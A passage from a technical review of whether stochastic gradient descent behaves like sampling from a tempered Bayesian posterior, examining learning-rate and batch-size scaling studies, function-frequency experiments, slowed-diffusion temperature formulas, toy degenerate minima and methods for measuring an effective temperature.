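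*Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (Shulgin, von Rütte and colleagues, 2026) collects exponents from four other studies, by the company DeepSeek, Li and colleagues, von Rütte and colleagues, and Filatov and colleagues (*Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm*, 2025). *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) varied the number of tokens from 10 to 166 billion at a fixed batch size. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) also varied the number of tokens at a fixed batch size.

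The table gives the power of the token count with which each quantity changes. The last two columns are calculated from the published exponents.

| Study | Best B | Best η | η/B | η/√B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.33 | −0.13 | −0.45 | −0.29 |
| Li and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.31 | −0.26 | 0.02 |
| von Rütte and colleagues | 0.82 | 0.28 | −0.54 | −0.13 |
| Filatov and colleagues | 0.45 | −0.28 | −0.73 | −0.51 |
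| Ajroldi and colleagues, both tuned | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.37 | −0.14 |
| Ajroldi and colleagues, one batch size | fixed | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| *Rethinking Language Model Scaling* | fixed | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer* | fixed | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A fixed β requires −1 in the relevant column, β = 1/log n requires about −0.96, and a fixed nβ requires 0. None of the studies comes near −1, even with η/B for all of them. With η/√B, most are closer to the 0 required by a fixed nβ, though few match it exactly. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) also found only a slight decline in the best learning rate, for models with up to 20.7 billion parameters trained on up to 100 billion tokens.

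With the exponent −0.32 and a constant gradient variance, ten times as much data lowers β by a factor of about 4.8, so the tuned run becomes hotter relative to the Bayesian posterior. The gradient variance would have to fall by a factor of 23 to keep β constant under Adam. That seems unlikely for language, because even an ideal model cannot predict most text with certainty, so its per-token gradients need not vanish.

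The comparison is rough because optimisers and tuning methods differ between the studies. DeepSeek also enlarged its models as it added data, which by itself tends to lower the best learning rate. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) questions whether the best learning rate follows a simple power law.

Weight decay could change the exponents too. In a network whose layers cancel any rescaling of the weights, the temperature depends on √(ηα/B), where α is the weight-decay coefficient. According to *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026), Bergsma and colleagues found that, for a model of fixed size, the best B/(ηα) divided by the number of tokens scales as the number of tokens to the power −0.52. The temperature would then fall with an exponent of only −0.24.

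How researchers add data also matters. In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer*, the best learning rate η hardly changed when the number of tokens n grew through larger batches alone. This shows only that η did not need to change when the number of steps stayed the same. If η/B is interpreted as a temperature, it falls as 1/n, as it would with a constant β, but the experimenters had set the batch size B proportional to n.

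### Erdil's learning rate for a language model

Ege Erdil tried to predict the learning rate itself instead of its scaling. His forum post *My impression of singular learning theory* describes SGD's stationary distribution as a form of tempered Bayes, with β set by the learning rate. To find the rate at which SGD would perform an ordinary Bayesian update on all D training tokens, he set SGD's nβ equal to D:

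2B/(ησ²) = D, so η = 2B/(σ²D).

Erdil guessed that σ² is about 1/N in a well-normalised network with N parameters, which means that per-token gradients have a length of about 1. The learning rate is then about 2NB/D. He concluded that this fits practice poorly, but warned that he might have miscalculated.

The algebra agrees with the isotropic formula at β = 1, but the result is implausible for plain SGD. For 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, Ajroldi and colleagues give a best batch size of about 1.6 million tokens, and Erdil's formula then yields a learning rate of about 54,000. SGD would be stable at that rate only if the curvature were at most 0.00004 in every direction.

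Adam's learning rate is on a different scale. With Adam's temperature and the same guess for the gradient variance, the condition becomes η = 2√(NB)/D, or about 0.001. This is about twice the 0.0005 given by the law that Ajroldi and colleagues fitted, but the agreement is probably a coincidence, because the two rates scale differently with N and D. At the best batch size, the formula's η grows as N^0.57 and falls as D^0.77, while the fitted rate falls as N^0.42 and rises slightly with D. For the smallest model and 300 billion tokens, the formula's η is about 40 times too low.

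Erdil suspected that low learning rates concentrate the parameters near the minimum loss, which may be all that training needs, and that convergence problems limit how high the rate can go. On this view, practitioners have no reason to aim for β = 1.

### Why the best settings need not reveal a temperature

For a single network, theory gives little reason to prefer β = 1 either, since one draw from the posterior usually predicts better as β rises. With unlimited time to equilibrate, lowering the learning rate would therefore keep helping, at least within one basin. In practice, training may end before a network with a low learning rate reaches the basin.

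Shulgin and colleagues show what this trade-off implies for SGD. A standard bound on the loss after n examples has the form

a·B/(ηn) + b·η/B,

where a depends on the distance to the minimum and b on the gradient noise. The first term is the progress still to be made, and the second is proportional to SGD's temperature. Their sum is smallest when η/B = √(a/(bn)), so the best ratio falls as 1/√n. No posterior or stationary distribution enters the derivation. For optimisers with normalised steps, which resemble Adam, the same kind of argument gives η/√B ∝ 1/√n at fixed momentum, whether the batch size is fixed or tuned.

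The exponent of −1/2 fits the measurements better than −1, but not perfectly. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) finds −1/3 more accurate and says that no well-tested theory predicts the correct value.

The best batch size can also grow for reasons of speed. McCandlish and colleagues define a critical batch size, at which training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. In their language model, it was 700 tokens early in training and averaged 100,000 over the run. As the loss falls, the gradient shrinks relative to its noise, so longer training makes larger batches worthwhile even when the goal is not to match a posterior.

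Learning-rate schedules add a further difficulty, because the published value is usually the peak rate. Ajroldi and colleagues held the rate constant for most of training and then lowered it to 0.00001 over the last 20% of the tokens. The peak rate that performed best after this decay was up to four times the rate that performed best before it. Before the decay, the lowest rate they tried, 0.00025, was always the best, so the optimum for a constant rate may be even lower. The peak rate therefore doesn't give the temperature of the final network, because the decay removes the noise from the earlier, hotter phase.

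An experiment by Shulgin and colleagues avoids this problem by using constant learning rates. For a transformer with 160 million parameters and a batch size of 32, the best learning rate fell from 0.003 to 0.001 after 2.5 billion tokens. Schedules alone therefore don't explain the decline, although two points on such a coarse grid don't determine an exponent.

A temperature describes only the parameter directions that have equilibrated. A run of 100 billion tokens with batches of 1.6 million has about 62,500 steps, and many shallow directions may need more than that to equilibrate. Ten times as much data would provide only about 3.5 times as many steps if the batch size grew as Ajroldi and colleagues recommend. The Jane Street post therefore restricts the 1/n rule to the late stage of training. Early in training, the parameters must travel the same distance regardless of how much data remains,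 so the best initial temperature should hardly depend on n.

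## Experiments that compare SGD solutions with a tempered posterior

Tuning experiments show which settings give good predictions, but not which solutions SGD reaches. A more direct test trains many networks and compares their solutions with draws from a posterior. The best-known agreement between SGD solutions and posterior draws holds across separate training runs, and it is consistent with almost any β.

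### How often SGD finds each classifier

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared networks by the functions they compute rather than by their weights. They identified each function by the labels it gives to a small test set, usually 100 images in two classes. A set of that size has 2^100, or about 10^30, possible labellings.

For each optimiser, the researchers trained between 10,000 and a million networks from random starting weights. They stopped each run after the first epoch with no training errors and counted how often each function appeared. For the Bayesian comparison, they used a Gaussian process, which approximates a Bayesian network with very wide layers.

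In the main experiment, a fully connected network was trained on 10,000 MNIST images to classify digits as odd or even, using squared error, a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of 0.01. A million SGD runs and a million posterior draws had 913 functions in common. These functions made up 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior draws. A few tens of them accounted for 90% of each sample, and their probabilities under SGD and under the posterior typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior.

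The correlation also appeared with convolutional networks trained on images of clothing, with a recurrent network trained on film reviews, and with the optimisers Adam, Adagrad, RMSprop and Adadelta. It was stronger with larger training sets.

The agreement between the optimiser and the posterior weakened when Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the posterior's probability but only 24.3% of the optimiser's. The optimiser's test error was 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the posterior.

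Test error also depended on batch size. With Adam and cross-entropy, it rose from 1.13% at a batch size of 32 to 2.20% at 128 and 2.67% at 512. Quadrupling the learning rate at 512 lowered the error to 2.14% and nearly reproduced the probabilities of the most common functions at 128. This fits keeping η/B constant better than keeping η/√B constant, the rule for Adam, which would only double the learning rate. However, the η/√B rule describes a stationary state, and these runs stopped early. With squared error, larger batches generalised better.

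### Why the agreement does not determine β

Mingard and colleagues define their posterior with a likelihood that is 1 if a function fits every training label and 0 otherwise. Tempering raises the likelihood to the power β, which leaves both values unchanged for every positive β. The posterior is therefore also unchanged, so SGD's agreement with it cannot show which β matches SGD best.

Tempering the prior as well would probably change little. Mingard and colleagues report that for ReLU networks, the exact distribution of the random weights has little effect on the probabilities of functions, as long as the distribution is reasonable.

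The experiments with cross-entropy use the all-or-nothing likelihood, but the main experiment treats the labels as the numbers −1 and 1 with Gaussian errors. With Gaussian errors, β does matter, because tempering divides the assumed error variance by β. Finding the β that fits SGD best would require repeating the comparison at several variances, and the main results do not include this. If the assumed variance is already very small, the posterior is concentrated almost entirely on functions that fit the labels exactly, so cooling it further has little effect.

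Another difficulty is that the spread between runs can come from the random starting weights rather than from gradient noise. Suppose a linear model has two weights with independent standard normal priors, and the data fix w₁ = 1 exactly but reveal nothing about w₂. If the starting weights are drawn from the prior, gradient descent on the full dataset moves w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ where it started, so over many runs the solutions have exactly the posterior distribution. There is no minibatch noise, so SGD's temperature by the formula ησ²/(2B) is zero. Mingard and colleagues cite Matthews and colleagues (2017) for a general version of this result for linear regression.

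One experiment on deep networks compared SGD with the neural tangent kernel, which approximates gradient descent in an infinitely wide network with an infinitesimal learning rate. Samples from the kernel missed many functions, but the functions they included made up 77.5% of the Gaussian process's probability and 65.8% of SGD's. Noiseless training therefore accounts for much but not all of the agreement between SGD and the Gaussian process in this experiment.

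Mingard and colleagues are cautious about explanations from statistical mechanics, because some of the assumptions may hold only after prohibitively long training. They prefer to argue that if some functions occupy vastly more of the parameter space than others, more starting points will probably lead to them. Randomised labels make these differences in volume smaller, which would explain the weaker correlation.

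### A temperature from slowed diffusion

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, propose a formula for β near a single minimum, starting from how far the weights have moved after time t. In ordinary diffusion this distance grows like √t. They found that late in training it grows more slowly, like t^(1/d_walk), where the walk dimension d_walk is greater than 2.

They compare the weights to a liquid seeping through porous rock, with low-loss parameters as the pores. The LLC λ describes how much low-loss volume there is. A second number, the spectral dimension d_s, describes how fast SGD explores it, since the volume visited by time t grows like t^(d_s/2). The two are related by

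d_walk = 2λ/d_s.

A diffusion coefficient is a squared distance divided by the time needed to cover that distance. Covering a distance ξ takes a time proportional to ξ^(d_walk), which gives

D = ξ²/ξ^(d_walk) = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s).

The length ξ is the scale over which the theory averages out small irregularities in the loss.

To describe the slowing, Hennick and De Baerdemacker replace the time derivative in the diffusion equation with a fractional derivative, which also depends on earlier rates of change. In a steady state this derivative is zero, and the density is proportional to exp(−γL_n/D), where γ is a friction coefficient. They set γ = 1, which makes D the loss-scale temperature. Hence

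β = 1/(nD).

So β would vary with the LLC, and the direction of the effect depends on ξ:

| λ/d_s | D at ξ = 0.5 | D at ξ = 1 | D at ξ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 16 | 1 | 0.063 |

Regions with a higher LLC are hotter if ξ is below 1 and colder if ξ is above 1. But ξ is a distance between weights, so choosing a different unit for the weights can change whether ξ is above or below 1.

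Hennick and De Baerdemacker call the formula a scaling law, not an exact relation, so D should be multiplied by an unknown constant. Without that constant, the temperatures are implausible. They argue that d_s cannot exceed λ, so D is at least 1 when ξ = 0.5. The effective sample size nβ = 1/D is then at most 1, as if the posterior had used no more than one training example. For their test settings, η = 0.01 and B = 128, the isotropic formula gives τ = 1 only if the gradient variance σ² is 25,600.

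The LLC, λ, also cancels out of D when d_s comes from the same run. Hennick and De Baerdemacker plot the logarithm of the distance moved against the logarithm of time, measure the slope a, and set d_s = 2λa. Then 2λ/d_s = 1/a, so D = ξ^(2 − 1/a) for any λ. Their experimental check that d_s stays below λ is equivalent to checking that a is below 1/2, which means only that the weights move more slowly than in ordinary diffusion.

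The measured slopes were 0.32 to 0.49 for small language models and 0.001 to 0.004 for image classifiers in the last stage of fine-tuning. At ξ = 0.5, a slope of 0.33 gives D ≈ 2 and a slope of 0.004 gives D ≈ 10^75, so a value of ξ that suits one network can be useless for another.

Slow movement can also occur in an ordinary quadratic valley, without a porous landscape. The distance moved along each direction stops growing once that direction has equilibrated. If the curvatures cover a wide range, this happens early in steep directions and late in shallow ones, so the total distance grows more and more slowly.

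### The assumptions behind a single D

Describing gradient noise normally requires a matrix of diffusion coefficients. To justify replacing this matrix with one number, Hennick and De Baerdemacker start from noise proportional to the Hessian H, with a diffusion matrix of about (η/B)H. They prove that a small enough learning rate η or a large enough batch size B brings this matrix as close as desired to a multiple of the identity.

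However, the proof measures absolute distance, and both matrices shrink to zero while the ratios between directions stay the same at every learning rate and batch size. The zero matrix is even closer to the true matrix than the multiple of the identity that the proof uses. As noted earlier, SGD with noise proportional to the Hessian matches a tempered posterior only if all the curvatures are equal.

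The theory also assumes batches large enough that gradient noise does not dominate the motion. But this noise keeps SGD from settling at a point, and its strength sets the temperature. D contains neither η nor B, so the formula does not predict how changing η or B affects the temperature, unless d_s or ξ changes too.

Finally, Hennick and De Baerdemacker assume that SGD reaches an approximate steady state. They acknowledge that noise might instead drive a permanent flow through the parameter space, and they leave open how long SGD takes to reach equilibrium. The slowed diffusion is a reason to doubt this assumption, because weights that are still moving away from their starting point have not reached a steady state.

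### The two-moons test

To test whether SGD solutions match a posterior, Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained 500 small networks on two moons, a standard artificial dataset in which the network must separate two interlocking crescents of points. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 units and trained for 200 epochs on 512 points. They discarded runs that did not converge, grouped the remaining solutions into clusters, and compared each cluster's share of SGD solutions with its share of SGLD samples from an approximate posterior.

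SGD favoured one cluster more than the posterior did. According to the theory, raising SGD's probabilities to the power nD should recover the likelihood. With this correction and ξ = 0.5, the KL divergence between the posterior and the corrected SGD distribution was only 0.009.

This is weaker evidence than it appears, because Hennick and De Baerdemacker fitted ξ by comparing the theory with the observed SGD distribution at different values of ξ. With few clusters, adjusting one parameter can greatly improve the fit. If there are two, raising the shares to a power of 0.18 and rescaling them turns a 90–10 split into 60–40, and other powers give any other split with the same majority.

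Taken literally, the power nD would be at least 512 here, which would put nearly all the probability in one cluster unless the shares are almost equal. Many other high powers would give a similar result, so a match would not determine D.

The steady-state formula also assumes that D is constant over the region it describes. It can be used to compare points within a region of constant LLC, but the test compares clusters, and the theory uses differences in LLC to explain why SGD favors some clusters over others.

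The SGLD chains started from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and LLC. If the chains seldom crossed between clusters, the posterior shares partly reflect this choice of starting points. The SGD runs were also short, with only 800 steps each at four batches per epoch. At η = 0.01, a direction with curvature below 0.125 takes more than 800 steps to equilibrate. As in the experiments of Mingard and colleagues, much of the spread between solutions may come from the random starting weights.

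A stronger test would fix ξ on one set of runs and then predict the cluster shares at other learning rates and batch sizes.

### Minima where gradient noise vanishes

Toy landscapes show why the noise near a degenerate minimum can prevent SGD from matching a posterior. Suppose a model predicts y as Q(w)x, where Q is a polynomial in the parameters, and the data are independent standard normal x and y. The best prediction is zero, and with a loss of ½(y − Q(w)x)² the expected excess loss is ½Q(w)². The gradient for one example is

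−∇Q(w) · x(y − Q(w)x).

Where Q = 0, the gradient for a single example is −xy∇Q, and the covariance of these gradients equals the Hessian. If ∇Q is also zero, every example's gradient is zero even though the model's errors are no smaller, so SGD stops at any learning rate and batch size.

For Q = w₁(w₁² + w₂²), the excess loss is zero along the line w₁ = 0, but the origin is more degenerate than the rest of the line, with a learning coefficient of 1/3 instead of 1/2. As n grows, the posterior concentrates at the origin.

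SGD also drifts towards the origin, but very slowly. Away from the origin, gradient noise pushes SGD off the line, and the slope of the valley walls then moves w₂ towards zero by about η²w₂³/B per step. With η = 0.01 and B = 20, a run that starts at w₂ = 1 is still at about 0.98 after 5,000 steps. This movement gets smaller as w₂ shrinks, so the drift keeps slowing.

Changing the model to Q = w₁²(w₁² + w₂²) stops even this drift, because ∇Q is now zero everywhere on the line. In simulations, SGD runs approach the line and then stay at a constant distance from the origin, even though no barrier blocks their way to it. The posterior still favours the origin, but only weakly, because λ is 1/4 everywhere on the line and only the multiplicity is higher at the origin.

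SGD can also favor the same minimum as the posterior for a reason unrelated to temperature. The model Q = (w + 1.8)(w − 1.8)² has a sharp minimum at −1.8 and a degenerate one at 1.8. With η = 0.01 and B = 20, nearly all simulated runs reach the degenerate minimum, where the posterior also concentrates, within 500 steps. But the sharp minimum has curvature h of about 168, so ηh is about 1.68, close to the limit of 2 at which SGD becomes unstable. Moving the minima further apart raises the barrier between them, which would slow the escape at a fixed temperature, but SGD escapes faster because the sharp minimum also becomes sharper.

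### Injected noise on the same landscapes

Langevin noise, which has the same strength everywhere and in every direction, has a different effect near these minima. In the landscape with Q = w₁(w₁² + w₂²), Langevin noise at temperature τ keeps the average excess loss at about τ/2 all along the valley. This produces a pull towards the origin of 2τ/w₂ per unit of time, which grows as w₂ shrinks, while SGD's pull on the same scale is (η/B)w₂³. If τ is chosen to make the two pulls equal at w₂ = 1, the Langevin pull is 10,000 times stronger than SGD's at w₂ = 0.1.

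*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) analyses this kind of motion for a broad class of losses. If the process starts where the loss is zero, it stays close to the set of zero-loss parameters as the inverse temperature, which corresponds to nβ in the notation used here, grows without limit. Larsson divides this set into pieces on which λ and the multiplicity are constant.

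The theorem shows that, on each piece, the rescaled Dirichlet form (an integral that determines how a diffusion moves) converges to that of a diffusion within the piece. If the limiting diffusion leaves a piece while staying inside the region under study, it can only enter a more singular one, with a smaller λ or the same λ and a higher multiplicity. This suggests that the process moves through more and more singular pieces and does not return.

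Larsson does not prove that the Langevin process itself converges to this motion, or that the motions on different pieces join into a single process. The loss must also be real-analytic (equal to a convergent power series around each point), which excludes networks with ReLU units.

For ordinary SGD, the requirement of isotropic noise matters most. Larsson describes noise whose covariance is the Hessian as a case of particular interest that the methods do not immediately cover. The toy landscapes have exactly this noise at their minima, where it can remove the pull altogether.

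The theorem is more directly relevant to SGLD, whose injected noise is isotropic. It suggests that a sampler estimating an LLC could drift along the zero-loss set towards a more singular point than the trained network, making the estimate too low. The term that pulls the sampler back towards the trained parameters would limit this drift.

### Reading a temperature from the training loss

An experimenter could also measure a temperature within one SGD run. The average excess loss under a tempered posterior is λτ, so dividing the measured excess loss by λ would give a value for τ.

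In a quadratic basin with small steps, SGD's average excess loss is η tr(C)/(4B). If all d directions curve upwards, λ is d/2, and dividing by it gives

τ = η tr(C)/(2Bd) = ησ²/(2B).

Dividing the excess loss by d/2, where d is the number of parameters, gives the temperature of the posterior closest to SGD by the KL divergence of Mandt and colleagues. Dividing the same excess loss by a smaller local learning coefficient (LLC), λ, raises the temperature by a factor of d/(2λ). One of Hennick and De Baerdemacker's MNIST network designs had 110,912 parameters and estimated LLCs of around 21, which makes the factor about 2,600. A run that appears to be at ordinary Bayes (β = 1) when the excess loss is divided by d/2 would have β = 0.0004 when it is divided by λ.

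Each calculation depends on an untested assumption. Dividing by d/2 assumes that every direction is curved. Dividing by λ allows for flat directions but assumes that SGD samples the tempered posterior, which the experiment should establish.

Fluctuations of the loss contain more information. For a quadratic loss, the excess loss under a tempered posterior has mean λτ and variance λτ². The variance divided by the mean is then τ, and no value of λ is needed. (The experimenter must use the loss on the full training set, because measurement noise from minibatches would inflate the variance.)

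If H and C share eigenvectors and direction i has temperature τ_i, the excess loss has mean ½Στ_i and variance ½Στ_i². The variance divided by the mean is therefore an average of the temperatures in which each is weighted by its own value. When gradient noise is unequal, a few very noisy directions can dominate this average.

### Temperatures from free energy and from response

*SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) defines a temperature through the trade-off between a low loss and a wide spread of weights. Its hypothesis is that SGD at a fixed learning rate minimises

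F = U − TS,

where U is the average training loss, S is the entropy of the weight distribution, and T is a temperature that rises with the learning rate.

For any given T, the density proportional to exp(−L_n/T) is the unique minimizer of F. The F of any other distribution is higher by T times its KL divergence from that density. If the minimum in the hypothesis is over all distributions, the hypothesis is therefore equivalent to saying that SGD samples from a tempered posterior with a flat prior.

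Sadrtdinov and colleagues prove this claim for isotropic noise in the normalised networks described earlier, if training keeps the length of the weight vector fixed. When weight decay determines the length, the minimised quantity gains another term, the weight-decay coefficient times half the squared length. They interpret the coefficient as the pressure of a gas and half the squared length as its volume.

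A weaker reading of the hypothesis compares only the distributions that SGD reaches at different learning rates. The temperature is then the slope dU/dS, the change in average loss divided by the change in entropy. In a quadratic basin with constant noise, U is η tr(C)/(4B) and S is (d/2) log η plus a constant. The slope is

dU/dS = η tr(C)/(2Bd),

which is again the KL-matched temperature. Here C can have any shape, provided the entropy is finite. So finding a temperature that rises steadily with the learning rate and minimises F within this family would not show that SGD samples a tempered posterior.

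*The effective noise of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) derives a temperature from the fluctuation–dissipation theorem, which relates a system's random fluctuations in equilibrium to its response to a weak force. For one parameter w with curvature h, applying a force f means subtracting fw from the loss, which moves the minimum by f/h. Under a tempered posterior the variance of w is τ/h, so dividing this variance by the shift per unit of force, 1/h, gives the temperature τ.

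For SGD in a single eigendirection shared by H and C, the same calculation gives that direction's temperature, ηc_i/(2B). Pushing each parameter in turn in the two-parameter normal model would therefore recover the two separate temperatures calculated earlier. The method doesn't require λ or the minimum loss. *The effective noise of Stochastic Gradient Descent* warns that the result may not be a true thermodynamic temperature and uses it only to measure the strength of the noise.

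*Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* (2026) also probes SGD with a weak force, in a high-dimensional linear regression whose data come from a known linear rule plus noise. It connects the violation of the fluctuation-dissipation theorem with generalisation.

The methods can give very different results for a single run. Suppose a quadratic basin has 1,000 directions at a temperature of 1 and ten at a temperature of 100, in arbitrary units, with shared eigenvectors.

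| Measurement | Temperature |
|---|---|
| Mean excess loss divided by d/2 | 2.0 |
| Change in loss divided by change in entropy | 2.0 |
| Variance of the loss divided by mean excess loss | 50.5 |
| Response to a push in a cool direction | 1 |
| Response to a push in a hot direction | 100 |

A tempered posterior would give the same temperature in every row, so comparing the loss variance or the responses with the mean excess loss could rule out a single β without sampling from a posterior.
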